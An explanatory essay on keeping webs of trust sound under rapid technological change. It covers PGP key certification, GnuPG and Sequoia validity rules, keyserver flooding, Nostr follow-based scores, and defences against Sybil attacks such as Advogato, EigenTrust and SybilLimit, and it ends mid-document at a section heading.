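# Keeping a web of trust intact during rapid technological change

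## What a web of trust is and how rapid change strains it

A web of trust is a network in which people decide whom to rely on by looking at what existing members have said about one another. No central authority decides who is trustworthy. If Ana relies on Ben, Ben vouches for Deniz and Deniz vouches for Emre, Ana can use that chain of statements to decide how far to trust Emre, whom she has never met. The term comes from cryptography, where Philip Zimmermann's email encryption program PGP popularized it in the early 1990s, but people had long used letters of introduction in the same way. Software can now take part too, since some people let AI assistants send messages and make payments for them.

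A web of trust depends on background facts that used to change slowly. A voice was hard to copy, a convincing fake identity took a lot of work to create, and an acquaintance who was careful last year was probably still careful this year. Much of what follows is about what happens when these facts change faster than members update their judgements of one another.

### Trust and vouches

Trust, in this setting, means relying on another party's conduct without being able to check it fully. The philosopher Richard Holton held that to rely on something happening is to plan around the supposition that it will, which a person can do while having doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* adopts his view on this point. Pettit (2004), who asked whether people can come to trust each other through Internet contact alone, similarly described relying on people as acting on the premise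 that they have a certain character or will probably behave in a certain way. The limit on checking matters as much as the reliance, because if Ana watches every step Ben takes, she is supervising him, and the more she supervises him, the less she trusts him.

Trust is also specific to a task. Russell Hardin described it as a three-part relation, "A trusts B to do X". Ana may trust Ben to compare a passport with a face but not to fix her boiler. For each task, she needs him to be both competent and willing. Someone can have one of these qualities without the other, like a careless friend who means well or a skilled swindler.

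Philosophers disagree about what sort of willingness trust requires. On what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, any motive will do as long as the risk of relying on the person is low. Annette Baier thought trust involved more than this, because a trusted friend can betray someone, whereas a broken alarm clock can only disappoint its owner. The risk-assessment definition is more convenient for a network that includes software, since it applies to an AI assistant without settling whether an assistant can betray anyone. However, it leaves out why people do what they are trusted to do, which matters once their incentives change.

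A vouch is a statement by one member about another. It can assert any of these:

- identity: this public key (a number used for checking signatures, explained below) belongs to this person;
- personhood: behind this account stands one real person, who is not also running others;
- reliability: this party will do some particular thing competently and honestly.

None of the three kinds of vouch implies the others, and many failures of these networks begin when somebody mistakes one kind for another. A known fraudster can have a correctly certified key. A real person with a correct key in her own name may keep a second key under an invented one. A programmer whom nobody has met or named may have ten years of good work behind a pseudonym. That record is decent evidence about the next piece of work, but it doesn't show who is doing it.

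### Keys, signatures and revocation

A key is a pair of linked numbers that a computer generates together. Ana keeps the private number secret and gives the public one to anybody who wants it. Her software uses the private number to compute a digital signature for a message, and anyone with the public number can test whether the signature matches the message. If someone changes even one letter of the message, the test fails. If the test passes, whoever holds the private number signed exactly this text.

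A public key does not by itself show who holds the matching private key, because anybody can generate a key pair and attach Ana's name to it. Once Ben is satisfied that a public key is Ana's, he can sign a statement that links her name to it. This statement, called a key certification, lets people who rely on Ben's checks use the key without repeating them.

Ben can check the key by phone, as Zimmermann (1994) suggested in *PGP User's Guide, Volume II*. The software condenses the key into a 16-byte "fingerprint", one person reads it aloud, and the other compares it with the fingerprint on his own screen. Zimmermann wanted the fingerprint to travel by a different channel from the key, because anyone who could intercept and alter the email carrying the key could do the same to an email carrying the fingerprint.

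Keys get lost and stolen, and vouches turn out to be mistaken. A revocation is a published statement that a key, credential or vouch should no longer be trusted. It protects only people who check for it before they act. An owner normally needs the private key to revoke it, so someone who has lost the key cannot issue a revocation that software will accept. PGP users can prepare for this by creating a revocation in advance, setting an expiry date, or naming another person who may revoke the key on their behalf.

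### The alternative: a certificate authority

Most people who check signatures online rely on certificate authorities instead of a web of trust. A certificate authority is an organisation that signs keys for everyone else. The user picks an authority instead of judging individual keys, and any key signed by that authority then counts as fully valid, as the Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* explains. Usually a root authority certifies intermediate authorities, which certify the keys of websites. In practice few users pick an authority, because applications such as browsers commonly come with more than a hundred root certificates installed.

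This is how Ana can verify her bank's website without knowing anyone at the bank, and it covers more than any web of friends can. But it also concentrates risk, because when an authority errs or a thief copies its private key, everyone whose software accepts that authority is exposed. If Ben is careless, he misleads only the people who accept his vouches, and any of them can stop accepting them. However, they first have to judge whether Ben is reliable, which takes work, and a newcomer whom no member has met can't join until somebody vouches for him.

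### What Ana can infer about Emre

Suppose Ana knows Ben and Carla, who both know Deniz. Only Deniz knows Emre. Ben and Carla have each certified Deniz's key, and Deniz has certified Emre's. Ana also has an AI assistant that answers her mail and pays small bills using its own key. Now Ana receives a signed message from Emre, who offers to sell her a used van and asks for a deposit.

Her software checks Emre's signature on the message, Deniz's signature on Emre's key, and Ben's and Carla's signatures on Deniz's key, and all of them are valid. Ana now has two friends' word that one key is Deniz's, and a statement signed with that key that another key is Emre's. To conclude that the message comes from Emre, she must also trust that Deniz checks properly before she signs. Ben and Carla certified only whose key it is, not how carefully Deniz checks. Ana can ask them about that. Deniz may also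 have published her signing practice, as some PGP users do, stating for instance that she inspects two government documents before signing.

Suppose, for illustration, that each vouch has a 90% chance of resting on a real check, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of Ben and Carla really checked Deniz's key is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. But Ana's only path to Emre runs through Deniz, so the chance that it is sound is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. A third friend who vouches for Deniz would raise this to just under 0.90, and adding more friends could never raise it above 0.90. The assumption of independence is also optimistic. If Ben and Carla met Deniz on the same evening and glanced at the same forged passport, their two vouches give Ana no more assurance than one would.

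The chain also contains no information about the van. Deniz could have correctly certified Emre's key even if she knew he was a cheat. Her certification also doesn't show whether Emre trades under other names. If Deniz added that Emre has always repaid her loans, Ana would learn something about how he treats a friend he will see again next week, which is a different matter from how he treats a stranger with a deposit.

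### Five strains

Copying a voice or a style of writing now takes much less money and skill than it used to. A caller who sounds like Ben could tell Ana that he has lost his key and read her the fingerprint of a new one. If she accepts it, the caller can then certify anybody in Ben's name. Zimmermann had recommended the telephone for people who would recognise each other's voices. But in *Re: PGP Key Signing HOWTO*, a 1999 message on a Debian mailing list, a participant objected that a forged voice could already fool people over the phone, and recommended asking questions only the real person could answer.

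*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) gives an idea of the pace of change. It repeated a 2021 listening game in which players judge whether a clip is real or fake. In 2021, players caught 72.9% of the fakes, which came from 13 systems. In 2026, they caught 61.3% of the fakes from commercial voice services, where guessing would catch half. Across all 138 systems in the 2026 round, they caught 71.2%, because older designs remain easy to spot and raise the average. Players also became worse at recognising real speech, which they identified correctly 64.1% of the time in 2026, compared with 72.7% for the smaller group in 2021. Ana could therefore also make the opposite mistake and hang up on the real Ben when he calls about a key he really has lost.

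These figures need some care because the players were volunteers hunting for fakes among strangers' voices, the two rounds used different recordings, and Müller also works for a company that sells synthetic speech. Ana knows Ben's voice and isn't expecting a trick, but it is not clear that this protects her. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers cloned the voice of a professor the listeners knew, and the listeners judged the clone correctly in 37% of cases. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that Barrington and colleagues found people took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners to the simulated scam calls in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) relied on hesitations, pauses and emotional tone, all of which current systems can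 increasingly imitate, and on average they did worse than chance.

Inventing people has also become cheap. Suppose five apparent colleagues of Emre write to Deniz over several months, each with their own history and manner, and all of them praise him. If one party writes for all five, Deniz learns nothing from their praise. The trick predates AI. LinuxReviews' *GPG Keysigning Party HOWTO* considers a man who generates twenty key pairs and has them sign one another. It treats the pattern as detectable, because keys from a real gathering carry signatures from many outsiders and have widely differing creation dates. Writing years of plausible correspondence for each invented person used to be laborious. *LLMs break the internet. Signing everything fixes it*, an undated essay by a developer promoting his own protocol, put GPT-4's price at about $0.00008 a word when that model was current. At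 that rate, ten thousand words for each of twenty invented people would have cost $16. The essay proposes cryptographic signatures as the solution because AI cannot fake them. That is true of signatures under somebody else's key, as long as the key stays secret and the algorithm holds, but whoever invents a person can also create a key for that person and sign with it.

Algorithms and software become unsafe with age. When Deniz certifies a key, her software signs a short digest of the key and the name, computed by a standard function. If researchers found a way to construct two different inputs with the same digest, a newcomer could prepare two records with matching digests, one joining a key to his own name and the other joining a different key to Emre's. He could show Deniz a genuine passport, have her certify the honest record, and then copy her signature to the other, where it would be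 equally valid, even though she had done nothing careless. In 1994 PGP computed fingerprints with a function named MD5, and its designer, Zimmermann, wrote that a future version would offer another, SHA. But even after members install a new version, the certifications they signed under the old function remain in circulation until somebody replaces them. A flaw in the software that stores Deniz's private key would be worse, because a thief with a copy of the key could sign whatever he wanted.

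Rapid change shifts the stakes members face and how much they need one another. Emre has bought translations from Deniz for years and always paid on time, so Deniz vouches that he pays his debts. Then an AI system starts to do the translations for almost nothing. Emre is the same man with the same key, but he no longer needs Deniz, and he still owes her for the last three jobs. On Hardin's account, trustworthy people keep faith because they want the relationship to continue, so Deniz's vouch has lost much of its support. If Baier is right that trust relies on goodwill, her vouch may have lost very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises difficulties for both accounts, since people can want to keep a relationship going while disregarding the other person, and they do seem to trust strangers without presuming goodwill. Deniz probably cannot tell which motive Emre had, because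 either would have produced punctual payments while the work kept coming. Higher stakes pose the same problem, since a record of repaying small debts doesn't show whether Emre would repay a large one.

Finally, an agent can change while its name stays the same. Over six months Ben has learned that payment requests from Ana's assistant are accurate, and he has stopped checking them. One night the supplier upgrades the assistant to a new model but keeps its name and key. The next request carries a valid signature, and the certification that ties the key to Ana's assistant is still correct. But Ben's six months of experience were with a system that no longer answers Ana's mail. People change too, but seldom overnight, and their friends usually notice. Ben's software will not find a revocation that would warn him, because no key was lost or stolen and Ana had no reason to publish one.

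## How chains of vouches work in PGP

A vouch in PGP certifies only who owns a key. Zimmermann added the web of trust to version 2.0 in 1992 for people who could not, or would not, rely on a certificate authority for this. In the manual, he wrote that he expected the web to grow as users each picked a few introducers, people whose certifications of other keys they would accept. Users would also collect signatures on their own keys from friends and colleagues and hand these out with the key. A stranger who received the key would then probably trust at least one or two of the signers.

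### From a meeting to a usable key

Before Ben signed Deniz's key, the two of them met, and Deniz showed him her passport and a slip of paper with her key's fingerprint, a string of 40 characters in recent versions. At home, Ben downloaded the key and checked that his own computer produced the same fingerprint. He then signed the key together with the name and email address on it. As careful signers do, he encrypted the result to Deniz's key and emailed it to that address, so that only someone who controlled both the mailbox and the private key could use it. Deniz decrypted it and published her key, now carrying Ben's signature, on a keyserver, a public database of keys. Ana's software later fetched the key and computed whether to accept it.

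Key-signing parties do the same for a roomful of people. Everyone confirms that their own fingerprint is correct on a printed list, then they form two lines and inspect each other's passports. If thirty people all check one another, they can produce 870 signatures from one evening.

### Belief in a key and trust in its owner

GnuPG, a free program that does the same job as PGP, records separately whether a key is Deniz's and whether Deniz is a careful signer. It calls the first "validity" and the second "owner-trust", which has four levels: unknown, none, marginal and full. Full trust means that Ana considers the person's signature as good as her own. The software can compute validity from signatures, but it can't work out owner-trust, so Ana has to enter it herself for every introducer.

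Trusting someone as a friend is a poor guide to whether their vouches are reliable. Bill Stewart recalled someone, he thought Zimmermann, describing a friend he could trust personally but who had terrible judgement (quoted on a cryptography mailing list by iang, 2025, in *People vs AI*).

This is also why trust does not pass along a chain by itself. Suppose Ana fully trusts Ben, who has signed Deniz's key. That key is then valid for her. But Deniz's signature on Emre's key doesn't count, because Ana has never rated Deniz. Hillebrand's *Trust Without Ceremonies* recounts that many users thought the web worked like "six degrees of separation". It cites Hal Finney's 1994 warning that people could communicate securely only with those at most two hops away, which for Ana would include Deniz but not Emre.

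OpenPGP, the open standard that PGP-style programs follow, lets Ben get around this by attaching a "trust depth" to his signature. An ordinary signature has a depth of 0 and covers only the key. A depth of 1 also makes Deniz an introducer, a depth of 2 lets her appoint further introducers, and so on. Ben can also limit her introductions to email addresses at a particular domain, which would suit someone who knows only her co-workers well.

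### Ana's network under two rules

Under the rule in GnuPG's handbook, Ana's software accepts a key as valid if she signed it herself, if one fully trusted introducer signed it, or if three marginally trusted introducers did. The signers' own keys must also be valid, and the path of signatures back to Ana's key can be at most five steps long. The Linux Foundation's introduction to the subject gives the same thresholds, which users can change.

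Suppose Ana has signed Ben's and Carla's keys but trusts each of them only marginally, because Ben hurries and Carla is new to this. Both have signed Deniz's key, and Deniz has signed Emre's. Two marginal signatures fall short of the three needed, so Deniz's key is only marginally valid. GnuPG lets only fully valid keys validate others, so Emre's key would not be valid even if Ana trusted Deniz fully. If a third friend whom Ana trusts marginally signed Deniz's key, it would become fully valid. Emre's key would then become valid too, provided that Ana trusted Deniz fully, because the path to him has three steps, well within the limit.

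*OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Walfield, 2022) sets out a different rule, which the newer program Sequoia uses. Each signature carries a trust amount, where 120 means full conviction and 60 is the customary value for partial conviction. The software treats each signature as a pipe whose width is its trust amount, and computes how much can flow from Ana to the key in question. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe, and the flows from separate paths add up. A key needs a flow of 120 to count as fully authenticated.

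Ana now gives Ben and Carla 60 each, with a trust depth of 1, and both certify Deniz's key at 120. Each path carries the smaller of 60 and 120, which is 60. The two paths add up to 120, so Deniz's key passes, even though the same two half-trusted introducers were not enough under GnuPG's default rule.

Emre's key still fails, because at a depth of 1 Ana accepts what Ben and Carla say about keys but does not accept introducers they appoint. For it to pass, she would have to raise both to a depth of 2, and they would have to name Deniz as an introducer. If Ben gave Deniz a depth of 5, Ana's software would cut it to 1, since nobody can pass on more authority than Ana granted. With these settings and a full-strength signature from Deniz, the flow to Emre is 120 and his key passes, although Ana has left it to Ben and Carla to judge Deniz. If Deniz were only half convinced and signed Emre's key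 at 60, the flow would be 60, however many friends vouched for Deniz.

The difference over Deniz's key reflects how much doubt Ana will accept. If each half-trusted friend has a 60% chance of having checked properly, independently of the others, then two friends leave a 16% chance that neither did, and three leave about a 6% chance that none did. GnuPG users can change the setting to two, which is the number the handbook's worked example assumes. Walfield prefers to treat the amounts as quantities of evidence rather than probabilities. He argues that people reason badly about probabilities, and that probabilities fit poorly with adversaries who make no mistakes and lie only when it benefits them. But he still assumes that the evidence is independent when he adds it up, so Ben and Carla would reach 120 even if the same forged passport had fooled them both.

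Neither rule can detect that two keys belong to one person. In *How to find and verify a trust path?*, Gillmor (2013) corrected a user who planned to require a certain number of marginal signatures so that an attacker would have to deceive that many people. If Ana assigns marginal trust to three keys that all belong to Ben, an attacker could get all three signatures by deceiving only him.

OpenPGP standardizes only part of this. It defines the fields for trust amounts and depths, and the current text, *OpenPGP* (Wouters, 2024), retains the trust signature that holds them. But according to Walfield, the standard did not specify how a program should use these fields to reach a decision, PGP and GnuPG did it differently, and neither documented its method. His draft lapsed in August 2022, though ArchWiki's instructions for Sequoia describe the same threshold of 120. So two people with identical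 signatures on their computers can get different answers about Deniz if they run different programs.

### The Linux kernel's web

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, still depend on a web of this kind. In 2011 intruders compromised core systems of kernel.org, which distributes the kernel's source code. Ryabitsev's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* explains that the administrators have since assumed that any part of the infrastructure may be compromised at any time, and have asked people to trust the developers instead of the servers. Developers sign each release, as well as tags, which mark particular states of the code. A valid signature shows that a copy downloaded from any server matches what was on the developer's own machine.

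A signature only helps if people know whose it is. A Linux kernel developer who wants to join the web of trust collects signatures from people already in it, typically at conferences and summits, and then submits their key to a shared keyring. To be admitted, the key must be reachable from the key of Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel, through at most five signatures. The developers keep the keyring in its own repository, where they can see what has been added, and they no longer depend on public keyservers.

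A path from Torvalds shows less than it may seem to. Debian's manual page for one of Sequoia's tools points out that a certification normally means only that the key is correct, yet most path-finding programs treat everyone who has received one as an introducer. A five-step path therefore consists of five identity checks, and nobody on it has necessarily judged whether the next person checks carefully. If each check had a 90% chance of being real, as in the earlier example, a single path of five would be sound only 59% of the time. Several separate paths to the same key would raise that figure, and kernel developers also have other evidence because they read one another's code for years.

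Kernel developers don't rely on the web of trust alone. Ryabitsev admits that "very few people understand how the Web of Trust works", and recommends combining it with trust on first use, in which the software accepts the first key it sees for a name and warns the user if a different one appears later. This catches an impostor only if the software has already seen the real key. For developers who find it daunting to build a web from nothing, Ryabitsev suggests having GnuPG fetch keys automatically over secure web connections. Certificate authorities vouch for those connections, so some developers start out relying on the kind of central authority that Zimmermann wanted people to be able to do without. There is now a proposal to replace the kernel's web with relationship credentials, which are statements, signed by two parties, that they know each other.

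### What went wrong with the public web

The kernel's developers needed their own keyring because the public keyservers had largely stopped working. Keyservers accepted signatures from anyone, on any key, and copied them to one another. They were also built never to delete anything, to make the network hard to censor, so a key's owner could not remove junk that an attacker attached to it. In 2019 attackers added so many thousands of worthless signatures to several well-known keys that GnuPG stalled when it tried to import them. The attackers signed with their own keys, so they did not have to forge anything, and the number of signatures overwhelmed GnuPG before it could apply any trust rule to discount them.

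GnuPG's developers responded by making the program ignore other people's signatures on keys from keyservers unless the user asks for them. This cut off the main source of signatures, but the validity rules still work on signatures obtained in other ways, so Hillebrand overstates the change in describing it as disabling the web of trust by default. The largest keyserver network shut down in 2021, when, according to Hillebrand, its operators could not carry out deletion requests under European privacy law. One proposed repair is for keyservers to publish a signature only after the key's owner has approved it. This would stop attackers from flooding somebody else's key, but it would give the owner an extra task.

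A deeper problem was that people did not agree on what the signatures meant. iang attributes the failure of the whole web to this. He says American users would sign a pseudonym's key if they were satisfied that they had met the person who used that name online. Stewart had signed the keys of "Lucky Green" and "Black Unicorn" this way, with 100% confidence in the first and perhaps 95% in the second. Europeans, by iang's account, lined up with passports and certified each other's legal names. Both practices are sensible, but someone who later found a signature could not tell which one the signer had followed. OpenPGP did provide four types of certification, meant to show how thoroughly the signer had checked. Walfield's rule treats all four alike, so even a signer who chose the right type would convey nothing extra to Sequoia's users.

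Published signatures also show who knows whom. Each one names two keys and carries a date, so several from the same evening can reveal who attended a meeting. Walfield writes that the web was designed for activists, whose signatures might need to stay private. Activists can keep them private, since Ana's software will use any signature stored on her own computer. But the purpose of the web was to find paths to strangers, and no stranger can find a path through private signatures.

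The work of building a web of trust put off people who had nothing to hide. Someone has to attend meetings, compare fingerprints, sign keys, distribute the results and rate every introducer. Doing this safely takes longer. Ryabitsev advises kernel developers to keep their certifying key, the one that signs other people's keys, on an encrypted drive away from their everyday computer, with a paper copy somewhere like a bank vault. Signing even one new colleague's key then means fetching the drive. People who sign many keys at many conferences also become hubs, with a large share of the paths running through them. A thief who copied a hub's certifying key could introduce impostors to everyone who relied on that person, and if the hub moved to a new key, the paths through the old one could disappear.

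Requiring several short paths reduces this dependence but takes more signing. Arch Linux, another version of the Linux operating system, documents a file-checking format that by default requires three designated trust anchors to certify a key before it is fully trusted. A thief with one anchor's key could not get a false key accepted. But someone has to choose the anchors in advance, so the system is closer to a small committee of authorities than to the web Zimmermann described.

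### Did it ever work?

Hillebrand calls PGP's web "a complete failure". In December 2025 the security researcher Peter Gutmann asked on a mailing list whether anything used the "cobweb of trust" or people just assumed that the key they had was good. One reply cited the keyring of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux and still organises key-signing parties, and another cited the Linux kernel.

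These two cases show that a web of trust can work, but the critics are largely right about Zimmermann's original plan for a web in which any two people might find a path between them. In both communities, members already deal with one another, have occasions to meet, and share software that an impostor could damage. Administrators maintain a keyring and decide what goes into it. Members also need to establish only whether a key belongs to the developer whose work they know. That developers still sign keys is limited evidence of success, since it doesn't show how many impostors the signatures have kept out. GnuPG's *Building your web of trust* advised beginners to start with one or two other people and sign each other's keys, and the webs that lasted have stayed closer to that than to a directory of everyone.

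### Inferring trust from ordinary follows

Hillebrand thinks it was a mistake to ask people for vouches at all. On the website of Damus, an app for the social network protocol Nostr, he argues that software can infer trust from what people already do. Nostr users sign everything they publish with their own keys, including which accounts they follow or mute and the small bitcoin payments they send to posts they like. Nobody has to attend a meeting, and the amount of signed data grows as people use the network.

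The simplest scoring method he describes comes from Coracle, a Nostr app. It counts how many of the people Ana follows follow a given account, and subtracts a penalty for those who have muted it. If Ana follows Ben and Carla and both follow Deniz, Deniz scores 2. Emre, whom only Deniz follows, scores 0. Other services adapt PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. They simulate many random walks that start at Ana's account and move from each account to one that it follows. The more often the walks land on an account, the higher it scores.

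These scores can help against spam, because a thousand fake accounts that follow one another gain nothing until real people follow them. They also help against crude impostors, because someone who copies Emre's name and picture onto a new key does not get his followers.

People follow comedians, rivals and accounts they enjoy arguing with, so a follow doesn't vouch for someone's identity, personhood or reliability. The scores also depend on habits unrelated to trust, such as how many accounts someone follows. Suppose a walk has an 85% chance of continuing at each step, Ana follows only Ben and Carla, and each of them follows only Deniz. If Deniz follows only Emre, 61% of walks from Ana reach him. If Deniz follows 200 accounts, including Emre's, about 0.3% do, even though her opinion of him is the same.

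As Hillebrand says, payments are a more expensive signal than follows. But a party that pays its own accounts gets most of the money back, so a payment is useful evidence only if it comes from someone Ana already has reason to trust. Hillebrand presents no measurements of how often any of these scores accept fake accounts or reject real ones.

He acknowledges three unsolved problems. Newcomers have no history and therefore no score, so they have trouble getting into existing networks, as they did in PGP. Follow lists are public, and they expose far more of a person's social life than a handful of key signatures did. Although the data is spread across many servers, a few central services currently compute the scores. Some developers want such services to publish signed scores that any app can use, so that users can choose among providers. Vertex, an existing service, objects that a published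 score is the same for everybody, while the right score for Ana depends on whom she knows. Its alternative is to compute the score afresh for each person who asks, which requires Ana to trust Vertex to compute it honestly.

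## Finding false identities from the shape of the network

Ana can't tell from GnuPG's rule or Sequoia's whether two keys belong to the same person. One party can therefore run many accounts that appear to belong to different people, have them vouch for one another, and outvote real members. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack and each false identity a Sybil.

Douceur (2002) argued in *The Sybil Attack* that a large network without a central authority cannot realistically prevent one party from posing as many. Suppose Ana knows strangers only through the messages they send. To find out whether two of them are different parties, she has to set a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. But a party with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as fifty members. Ana also has to test everybody at once, because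 otherwise one computer can solve the puzzles for any number of identities, one after another.

Accepting other people's vouches makes this worse. If Ana accepts anyone for whom three accepted members vouch, a party that gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Douceur named PGP's web of trust as a system with this weakness. He argued that members could resist only if they all had nearly equal resources, tested all newcomers at the same time, and required more vouches than there were dishonest parties in the whole network. He thought none of these conditions was realistic on a large scale.

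Attackers can get around puzzles that need human effort, which once seemed to limit them to what one person had time to solve. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, reports that by 2010 people were selling solutions for as little as a dollar per thousand. A program can now pass every challenge of one common type in no more attempts than a person needs.

### Attack edges

Ana's software can do better if it also knows who has links with whom. An attacker can freely link false identities to one another, but can link one to an honest member only if that member agrees. A link between an honest member and a false identity is called an attack edge. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) explains that creating more false identities does not increase the number of attack edges, which depends on how many links of trust the attacker can form with honest people.

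If a thousand false identities have only five links to real people (attack edges), removing those five would cut all thousand off from the rest of the network. A thousand real people would usually have many more links to everyone else. Structural defences either look for this kind of bottleneck or limit how much trust can pass through it. They work only if attack edges are scarce and honest members are well connected to one another.

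### Advogato: a limited supply of trust

*Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) describes an early defence of this kind, which Levien built for Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in 1999. Members certified one another, and the site's software used these certifications to work out who belonged to the community, starting from a trusted "seed".

Sequoia's rule evaluates each key separately, so an introducer whom Ana trusts at 120 could certify a thousand false keys and all would pass. Advogato evaluates all accounts together and makes them share one supply of trust. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) reports that the site gave the seed a capacity of 800 units, accounts one or two steps away 200 each, and accounts three steps away 50 each. Every accepted account uses one unit and can pass the rest of its capacity to accounts it has certified.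 The software then finds the flow that gets the most accounts accepted.

If an attacker tricks a member three steps from the seed into certifying a false identity, at most 49 units can pass through that member, so the attacker can get at most 49 false identities accepted, however many he creates. If he deceives several members, their limits add up.

Ruderman found a flaw in this guarantee. Capacities depend on distance from the seed, and an attacker can shorten that distance. In his example, the attacker deceives one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 distant members with a capacity of 1 each. The distant members have nothing to pass on, so the limit should be 399. But a false identity certified by the first member can certify the 400 distant members, which brings them closer to the seed and raises their capacity to 25 each. The limit then becomes 399 + 400 × 24 = 9,999.

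People also certified accounts carelessly. Someone signed up as "rms", claiming to be the free-software leader Richard Stallman, and 288 members certified the fake account at the highest level. One of them was fairly sure the account wasn't Stallman's but thought Stallman deserved the credit anyway. Levien reported very little spam or abuse on Advogato and considered this strong anecdotal evidence for his method. But the site had only a little over 1,000 active accounts at the time, and it is not clear that anyone had seriously tried to flood it.

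### EigenTrust: scores that depend on other scores

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) deals with file-sharing networks in which some participants (peers) send out fake files. Each peer counts its good downloads from every other peer and subtracts the bad ones. It then replaces negative results with zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1 and a false identity cannot give its partner an unlimited amount.

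The software then looks for scores that satisfy this equation:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

- t is the list of trust scores, one for each peer, which add up to 1.
- C is a table in which row i, column j holds the share of peer i's trust that goes to peer j.
- Cᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying it by t adds up the trust each peer receives, with more weight on trust from peers who have high scores themselves.
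- p is a list that divides a total of 1 among a few peers chosen in advance as trustworthy, and gives everyone else 0.
- a is a number between 0 and 1, the share of trust that goes back to the pre-trusted peers in each round.

Since t appears on both sides, the software starts with a guess, computes the right-hand side, and repeats with the result as the new t until t hardly changes. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten rounds.

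Suppose Ana is the only pre-trusted peer and gives all her trust to Ben. Ben gives 80% of his to Ana and 20% to F, a false identity that once sent him a good file. F gives all its trust to G, another false identity run by the same party, and G gives all its trust back to F. With a = 0.2 and all the trust starting with Ana, the scores develop like this:

| | Ana | Ben | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
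| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 0.712 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0 |
| Round 3 | 0.302 | 0.570 | 0.026 | 0.102 |
| Final | 0.410 | 0.328 | 0.146 | 0.117 |

In round 2, F receives 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 from Ben. Together, F and G end up with about 26% of the trust. Adding a thousand more false identities behind F would not increase that total, because all of it has to come through Ben. If a were 0, F and G would eventually hold all the trust, since it would flow in from Ben and never flow out. If a were 0.5, they would hold only about 6%, but the scores would depend more heavily on who chose the pre-trusted peers. If an attacker got one of his own identities onto that list, that identity would start out with trust.

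In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of peers worked together against it. A single score makes sense for file sharing because a file is either genuine or it isn't. The developer rekmarks considered EigenTrust for a cryptocurrency wallet's plugins, but wrote in February 2026 that he didn't think it would have worked. One plugin might send notifications while another controlled the user's savings, and a single score for their publishers would not distinguish between those risks.

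### Why the starting point matters

In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation rule can resist false identities, apart from trivial rules such as giving everyone the same score. A symmetric rule scores accounts only by the pattern of links, and treats no account as special from the start. If Emre has a low score under such a rule, he can create one false identity for every member and link them in the same way as the originals. The network then consists of two identical halves. A symmetric rule has to give the copy of the highest-scoring member the same score as the original, so Emre now controls an account that is tied for first place. Ruderman used the same copying argument to show that a trust metric needs a trusted seed.

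This argument does not apply to a rule that starts from Ana's own account. Emre can copy her account too, but her software starts from the original, which has no links to anyone in his copy.

Suppose Ana's software scores Emre by the largest amount of trust that can flow from her to him, much as Sequoia does for keys. All the trust that reaches his accounts must pass through links that other people have given him. Creating more accounts doesn't increase how much trust those links can carry, so none of his accounts can score higher than he did with one. Cheng and Friedman gave general conditions under which flow-based rules have this property.

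But all of Emre's accounts might score as high as he did, a criticism Yu and colleagues make of earlier defences against inflated ratings. Emre can't make himself look more trustworthy to Ana, but he could still cast a thousand votes in a poll open to everyone with his score. Preventing that requires a limit on how many accounts are accepted, like Advogato's.

### Random walks

The later defences get such a limit from random walks, which some Nostr services also use for their scores. If there are few attack edges, a short walk from an honest member will probably stay among honest members. In a network with n honest members and g attack edges, a walk of l steps from a random honest member crosses an attack edge with probability at most gl/n.

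SybilGuard, an earlier design by Yu and colleagues, uses walks called routes, which follow fixed directions. For each link a route can arrive by, a member decides in advance which link it will leave by. If two routes cross the same link in the same direction, they stay together from then on. Ana's software follows a route from her account, and Deniz's software does the same from hers. Ana accepts Deniz if the two routes meet at some member and Deniz has registered her key there. Routes of roughly √n × log n steps are long enough that two honest members' routes will very probably meet.

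A false identity's route normally has to enter through an attack edge to meet Ana's. Routes that enter through the same attack edge merge and differ only in how many steps they have left. Each of these routes can register only one key, so an attack edge lets in at most about as many false identities as a route has steps. In a simulated network of a million honest members, this limit was nearly 2,000 per attack edge.

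SybilLimit replaces the long route with many short ones of roughly log n steps, and accepts only about 10 false identities per attack edge in the same network. Short routes are also less likely to cross an attack edge. With 100 attack edges, the formula above gives a chance of up to 20% for a 2,000-step route, compared with 0.1% for a 10-step route. SybilLimit's guarantee holds for up to about 100,000 attack edges in this network, compared with about 15,000 for SybilGuard. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method based on the same property of social networks could improve on SybilLimit by more than a factor of about log n.

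*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presents SybilRank, which is designed for a company that can see its whole network of friendships. Staff divide a fixed amount of trust among some accounts they have confirmed are real. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends. The software stops after about log n rounds, divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and ranks the accounts by the result.

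Stopping early is essential. In a nine-account example by Cao and colleagues, all five real accounts had more trust per friend than any of the four false ones after four rounds, but the difference had disappeared after more than fifty. Dividing trust by the number of friends prevents false identities from raising their rank by befriending one another. If attack edges are spread randomly and honest members are well connected, at most on the order of log n false identities per attack edge rank above honest ones.

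### How well this worked on real networks

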